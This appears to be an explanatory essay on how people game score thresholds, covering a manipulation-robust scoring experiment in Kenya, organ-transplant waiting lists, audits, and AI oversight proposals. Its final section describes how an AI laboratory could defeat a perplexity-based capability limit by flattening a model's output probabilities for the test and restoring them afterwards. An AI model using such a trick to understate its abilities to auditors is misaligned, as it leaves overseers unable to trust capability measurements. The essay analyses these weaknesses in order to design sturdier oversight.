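In the simple model of a threshold, people change their behaviour when passing is worth more to them than the effort or money it takes to pass in the easiest way. An institution can discourage gaming by making it harder or less rewarding. It can also expect some gaming and adjust for it when using the score. These remedies have drawbacks, and researchers have tested only some of them in practice.

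### Less weight on inputs that are easy to change

A scholarship test can be a better guide to ability when the college relies on it less. Suppose Anna has a true ability of 70 and no coaching. Ben has a true ability of 60, but his parents can buy coaching that adds up to 20 points to his score without teaching him anything useful. If the scholarship money depends entirely on the test, they buy all the coaching, and Ben scores 80 to Anna's 70. If the money depends only 40 percent as much on the test, coaching pays less, so they buy 40 percent as much. Ben then scores 68, behind Anna's 70.

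Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, proved a general version of this. In their model, people differ both in true quality and in how easily they can game the score. The damage comes from differences in gaming ability, because if everyone gamed equally well, all scores would rise by the same amount and the institution could subtract it.

The institution tries to match each person's benefit to their true quality. It sets the benefit at a weight β times the person's score, plus a constant. The score is the person's true quality plus β times their gaming ability, so a higher weight brings more gaming. In Frankel and Kartik's main numerical example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, where the first term comes from underusing real differences between people and the second from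 gaming.

| How the institution chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1 |
| Fits data from before anyone had a reason to game | 1 | 1 |
| Refits to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An institution that relies on the old data does no better here than one that ignores the score. Refitting removes most of the error, but the resulting weight of 0.68 is still too high. Because that weight fits the current data best, lowering it slightly would barely worsen the fit. It would also reduce gaming and so make the data more informative, which would more than make up for the worse fit.

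The best weight is hard to stick to, because once the institution has set it at 0.59, people game less, and an analyst who looks at the new data will find that 0.74 fits better. If the institution then raises the weight to 0.74, the gaming returns. A bank with many competitors may have to raise it anyway, because keeping its own weight low barely changes how much borrowers game, and it would lose business to banks that use the data fully.

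The result holds only if gaming is pure waste. If a college also values the skills that help students raise their scores, it may do better by giving those scores more weight. The model applies to benefits that rise gradually with the score, so it can't be used to decide where to put a cutoff.

The American liver transplant waiting list gives some evidence for the remedy, since hospitals apparently used intensive care less once it no longer raised a patient's priority. That was an extreme case, because the weight given to intensive care fell to zero.

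### A field experiment in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change their phone use in response. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), which recounts this case, tested whether a scoring rule can allow for gaming in advance. In a four-part experiment, the researchers gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to traits the app predicted, such as income.

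1. In some weeks the app only recorded phone use, which showed how people behaved when they had no reason to change.
2. In other weeks it paid each participant for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each one.
3. The researchers fitted two kinds of rule. The standard rule used whatever best predicted a trait in the unpaid weeks, while the robust rule also allowed for how far each behaviour would move once it earned money.
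4. The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people who used their phones like, say, a high earner. Chance decided which rule a participant faced and whether they saw the formula.

People found texts easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones. In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the number of texts sent was the easiest tested behaviour to change. High earners tended to send fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.1 cents. The robust rule kept most of the reward for outgoing calls and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to change.

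The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the traits. The first column of figures is calculated from the unpaid weeks.

| Rule | No reward for changing | Reward, formula secret | Reward, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3 percent above that of the secret standard rule, so an institution that switched to the robust rule when it published its formula would avoid more than half of that increase. With both formulas disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When nobody had a reason to game the rules, the robust rule's error was only 8 cents higher than the standard rule's.

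The experiment was more like a game than a loan application, because participants stood to gain a few dollars and the app had openly invited them to act like someone else. Phone use predicted their traits poorly, explaining about 3 percent of the differences in income. For income alone, the advantage of the robust rule was too small to distinguish from chance. Payments also rose smoothly with the score, so the experiment didn't test a cutoff.

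A lender would also have to find out how easily people can change each input, which took Björkegren and colleagues weeks of paid experiments. They also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess. The guesses matched the experimental measurements only loosely (a correlation of 0.30), but in simulations they still improved the rule for predicting income without making the rule for predicting intelligence much worse. Dropping every input that is easy to change would be simpler still, but in some simulations this made predictions worse, because texting habits carry information even though people can change them.

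### Secrecy

The Kenyan participants who did not see the formula were bad at gaming it. In 61 percent of the researchers' estimates, they changed a behaviour in the direction that lost money. Among those who saw the formula, 75 percent of the estimates were in the direction that earned money. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to mean much alone, but the contrast between the groups is clear. Colombia's government kept its second poverty formula secret to make it harder to game, after officials had learned the first.

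But people can often guess from the questions what affects their score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites research on a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 percent, apparently to look poorer. People can also work out a formula through repeated attempts, as the loan officers at the European bank and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did.

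Secrecy also hinders real improvement. A borrower who doesn't know that card debt lowers the score has less reason to pay it off. Outsiders can't check a secret formula for mistakes. EU data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. And a rule can't be kept secret from the scored party if that party writes it, as AI developers do.

Schools use a better version of this remedy, publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but keeping the exam questions secret. An outside evaluator can likewise test an AI model on questions the developer has never seen, so that the developer can't train the model on the answers.

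### A slope instead of a cliff

A graded rule makes each extra point worth less. The best field evidence for this comes from Pakistan, where wage earners stopped bunching just below tax thresholds when a gradual schedule replaced one with jumps in the tax owed.

Grading the consequences of a score can also spread gaming to people who were too far from the old cutoff to bother, whereas a cutoff leaves most scores unchanged. Suppose the first extra point of credit score costs a buyer $10, the second $20, the third $30, and so on. If each point is worth $100 in better loan terms, every buyer will add about ten points, including those who were nowhere near the cutoff. If some buyers can add points more cheaply than others, the ranking changes too.

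Anagnostides and colleagues describe how the American lung transplant waiting list has moved to *continuous distribution*, which ranks patients by a single score that combines several factors. Without tiers, a small change in treatment can't move a patient across a boundary and ahead of everyone in the tier below. Doctors can still influence such a score, though, because they choose some of the treatments that feed into it.

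Even a continuous score can contain a cliff if one of its inputs is yes-or-no. Suppose a heart transplant waiting list scored patients out of 100 and gave ten points for a balloon pump. A patient with 60 points who received a pump would jump past everyone between 60 and 70. To shrink that jump, the designers would have to give fewer points for pumps, which would also lower the priority of patients who really need one.

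Anagnostides and colleagues accept that trade. They recommend basing urgency more on measurements that hospitals can't easily influence and less on devices. They would also rely less on waiting time, which hospitals can lengthen by listing patients early. Waiting time is also a poor guide for the sickest patients. Among the most urgent heart candidates who died on the list between 2010 and 2024, about one in seven died within a week of joining it.

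Some decisions leave little room for a graded response. Two patients can't share a heart, so a finer score can only change the order in which patients are offered one. A company can release an AI model to a few customers before releasing it to everyone, but it can't take back the weights once it has published them.

### Moving the cutoff

An institution that needs a cutoff can make it stricter than the level it cares about. In the earlier example, passing was worth $10,000 to a home buyer and each point cost $500, so buyers would pay for up to 20 points. A lender that wants only buyers with a true score of 580 or more could set the cutoff at 600. Buyers with true scores from 580 to 599 would then pay to reach it, but a buyer at 579 would not, because the 21 points would cost $10,500.

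The lender gets exactly the borrowers it wanted, but at the borrowers' expense. A buyer at 580 has to spend $10,000 on gaming the score to get a loan they already deserved, and a buyer at 590 who refuses to game it is turned away. The margin also has to match what gaming costs people. Buyers who can hide their debts with a cousin's loan for $50 a point could gain 200 points, and a cutoff high enough to stop them would exclude almost everyone else.

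### Records of every attempt

Berg and colleagues could detect gaming at the European bank because an obscure system had recorded every rating the officers requested. With such a log, a bank could ask for documentation whenever an officer changes a figure after a rejection, and review every loan that took several attempts.

Storing the attempts costs almost nothing, and officers who have corrected a real mistake can show the document. But most officers at this bank didn't know about the log, so the study shows that a log can reveal gaming but not that it deters it. Officers who know about the log may try out their numbers on paper first. The most practised officers at the bank seemed to need fewer attempts anyway.

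The same remedy suits safety calculations and AI tests. A chemical company could keep each draft of a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), with the date and the reason for every changed input. An AI developer could record every run of a dangerous-capability test, including runs on earlier versions of the model. A similar record of xAI's honesty test runs would have shown whether an earlier version of Grok 4.1 had failed.

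### Required sensitivity analysis

When a score rests on estimates, the institution can ask for the range of results that reasonable estimates would give. Only one of the 15 British fuel-tank studies included even a basic analysis of this kind. In the earlier example of two analysts and one tank, a regulator that saw both results would know that the result depended on the chances of ignition and of someone being nearby, and could ask the company to measure how often people walk past the tank.

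The regulator also needs a rule for ranges that cross a threshold. If it always demands the stricter level, companies will buy a lot of equipment they don't need, because LOPA inputs are so uncertain that many ranges will cross a threshold. If it lets the company choose, the company can game the threshold again. A company could also report a range narrow enough to avoid crossing a threshold, so someone else should set the input values it has to test. Nobody seems to have measured whether requiring companies to report ranges reduces gaming.

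### Random audits

Audits raise the average cost of gaming by the chance of getting caught times the penalty. Suppose a false entry is worth $10,000 to a home buyer, and auditors check one file in 20 and catch every false entry in the files they check. A penalty of $200,000 would cancel the average gain, but few home buyers could pay that much. A lender that can collect at most $40,000 would have to check one file in four to have the same effect.

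Auditors can check more files just above a cutoff, where gaming is most likely. They should also check files elsewhere, because the batch of matching forms in Colombia had scores far from the cutoff.

The European bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of its loans, but its officers still manipulated ratings. They seem to have chosen methods that the check would miss, such as leaving out a debt, because an omission required no document.

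Audits are weakest against gaming that changes the facts rather than misreporting them. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits of heart patients' devices, with a penalty if a board decides that a device had no clinical justification. They cite theoretical work in which even a few checks greatly improve behaviour. But a patient recorded as having a balloon pump does have one, so the board must judge whether the patient needed it. The boards that review exception requests approved more than 95 percent of them, so it isn't clear that they would be strict in an audit.

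Hospitals may also change when they operate if they know when a review ends. The rating period for American transplant centres closes in April. Anagnostides and colleagues found that centres accepted more hearts and did more transplants in May, as if they had put off risky operations until the new period. The effect was small, and staffing or the supply of organs might explain some of it. Unannounced checks would avoid the problem.

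### What happened when regulators watched

Closer monitoring of the organ system has had good and bad effects. The regional organisations that collect donated organs must normally offer each one to patients in the order of the list, but they may skip the list if they think the organ would otherwise spoil. Since 2021, regulators have watched more closely how many organs each organisation wastes, which gave the organisations a reason to place organs quickly. The share of kidneys placed out of sequence rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023.

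Some of those exceptions must have saved organs. But the number of discarded organs rose over the same period, which is hard to explain if the organisations skipped the list only to prevent waste. Anagnostides and colleagues give the simpler reason that calling one favoured hospital takes much less work than making hundreds of offers.

In 2025 federal officials began to scrutinise the exceptions. The share of organs allocated out of sequence fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026. Organs still spoiled about as fast as before, so the organisations probably could have followed the sequence in many of the earlier cases. Without a comparison group, however, the figures can't establish that the scrutiny caused the fall, and they don't show whether more organs went to waste as a result.

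Anagnostides and colleagues want to replace the organisations' discretion with fixed conditions, such as a limit on how long an organ has been without blood. Such a limit would be easier to check, but it would also be a new threshold. An organisation that wanted to skip the list could make its early offers slowly until the organ reached the limit.

### Outside measurement and early warnings for AI

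The European bank's records also support having someone with no stake in the result do the measuring, because the credit bureau's score was the part of the rating that officers could not improve by trying again.

AI developers mostly measure their own models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' claims, and they grade audits by how much confidence the result deserves. The first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out an audit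 at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

An audit of the whole company makes splitting harder, because a risky system the company uses only internally still counts. The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measurements instead of confirming the ones the company picked. An audit's conclusions would lapse when something they depend on, such as the model, changes.

Auditors can also have a stake in the result if the company they examine pays them and can replace them next year. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to stop companies shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a public body to audit the auditors. They also want other ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could benefit from more auditing, but the safeguards are still sensible.

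The assurance level could itself become a target. Just as suppliers of safety equipment advertised a "SIL 3 pump", an AI company could advertise "AAL-2" after an audit of its least worrying product. The label means little unless it comes with the scope of the audit and a list of what the company withheld. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the company removed much of the most informative evidence before METR published.

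A developer can also set an early-warning line below its real threshold. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can solve 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and users may later find tools that add 15 points to its score. A model that scores 40 percent in the developer's own test could reach 55 percent after release. A warning line at 35 percent would catch it. If crossing that line leads only to more thorough tests, the burden is small and the developer has little reason to game it.

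The margin causes some false alarms. It can also become too small if models improve faster than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on an index of many benchmarks accelerated by about 90 percent in April 2024. A developer whose margin allowed for a year of progress at the old rate would have been covered for only about six months. Anthropic dropped one such margin from its early policy because it thought nobody could predict progress well enough to set it.

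### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested the yardstick. He had written in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

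The metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those probabilities are always 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words. If they are 1/2 for one word and 1/8 for the next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that a model could not go below without new safeguards.

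Perplexity avoids several of the problems with capability tests. It doesn't depend on how many attempts a tester allows, which tools the model has or whether it refuses to answer. It is a single number and improves gradually during training, so a company can see when a model is approaching a limit. An outside body could measure every company's models on the same fresh text. If the companies set the limits together, none could relax its own when a model got close.

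Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also warned that it would push laboratories towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

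A laboratory scored on perplexity would want its model to look worse than it is, and could easily arrange this. Suppose a model gives its top choice for the next word a probability of 80 percent and two other words 10 percent each, and the top choice is right 80 percent of the time. Its perplexity is about 1.9. If the laboratory flattens those probabilities to 50, 25 and 25 percent, perplexity rises to 2.3, but the model still ranks the same word first every time. The laboratory can undo the change after the test. An auditor with full access to the model could detect this, but one who sees only the numbers the laboratory sends could not.

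Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because a laboratory could use it openly. It could stop improving its model's text prediction just short of the limit and spend the money on reinforcement learning for programming or research tasks instead. The model would become more capable, but its perplexity might not improve. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. This timing fits Kaplan's argument, though it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

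The cost and benefit model also supports Kaplan. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory at the limit would lose $1 billion by waiting until it had adequate safeguards. If it could avoid that wait by shifting its spending to reinforcement learning at a cost of $200 million, it would save $800 million. Flattening the probabilities would cost almost nothing. The leading companies stand to gain so much from a better model that even an expensive way round the limit could be worth taking. The home buyer with a willing cousin faces the same choice with less money at stake.

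Perplexity could still serve as an early warning. Outsiders would have to measure it on secret text, with access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and a low value should lead to more tests instead of a halt. For the limits, laboratories would need to combine it with tests of what the finished model can do and a count of all the computation used to train it, including reinforcement learning. Each addition closes one cheap way of avoiding the limits but leaves the next cheapest open. The plan will work only if building the safeguards costs a laboratory less than any way of avoiding them.
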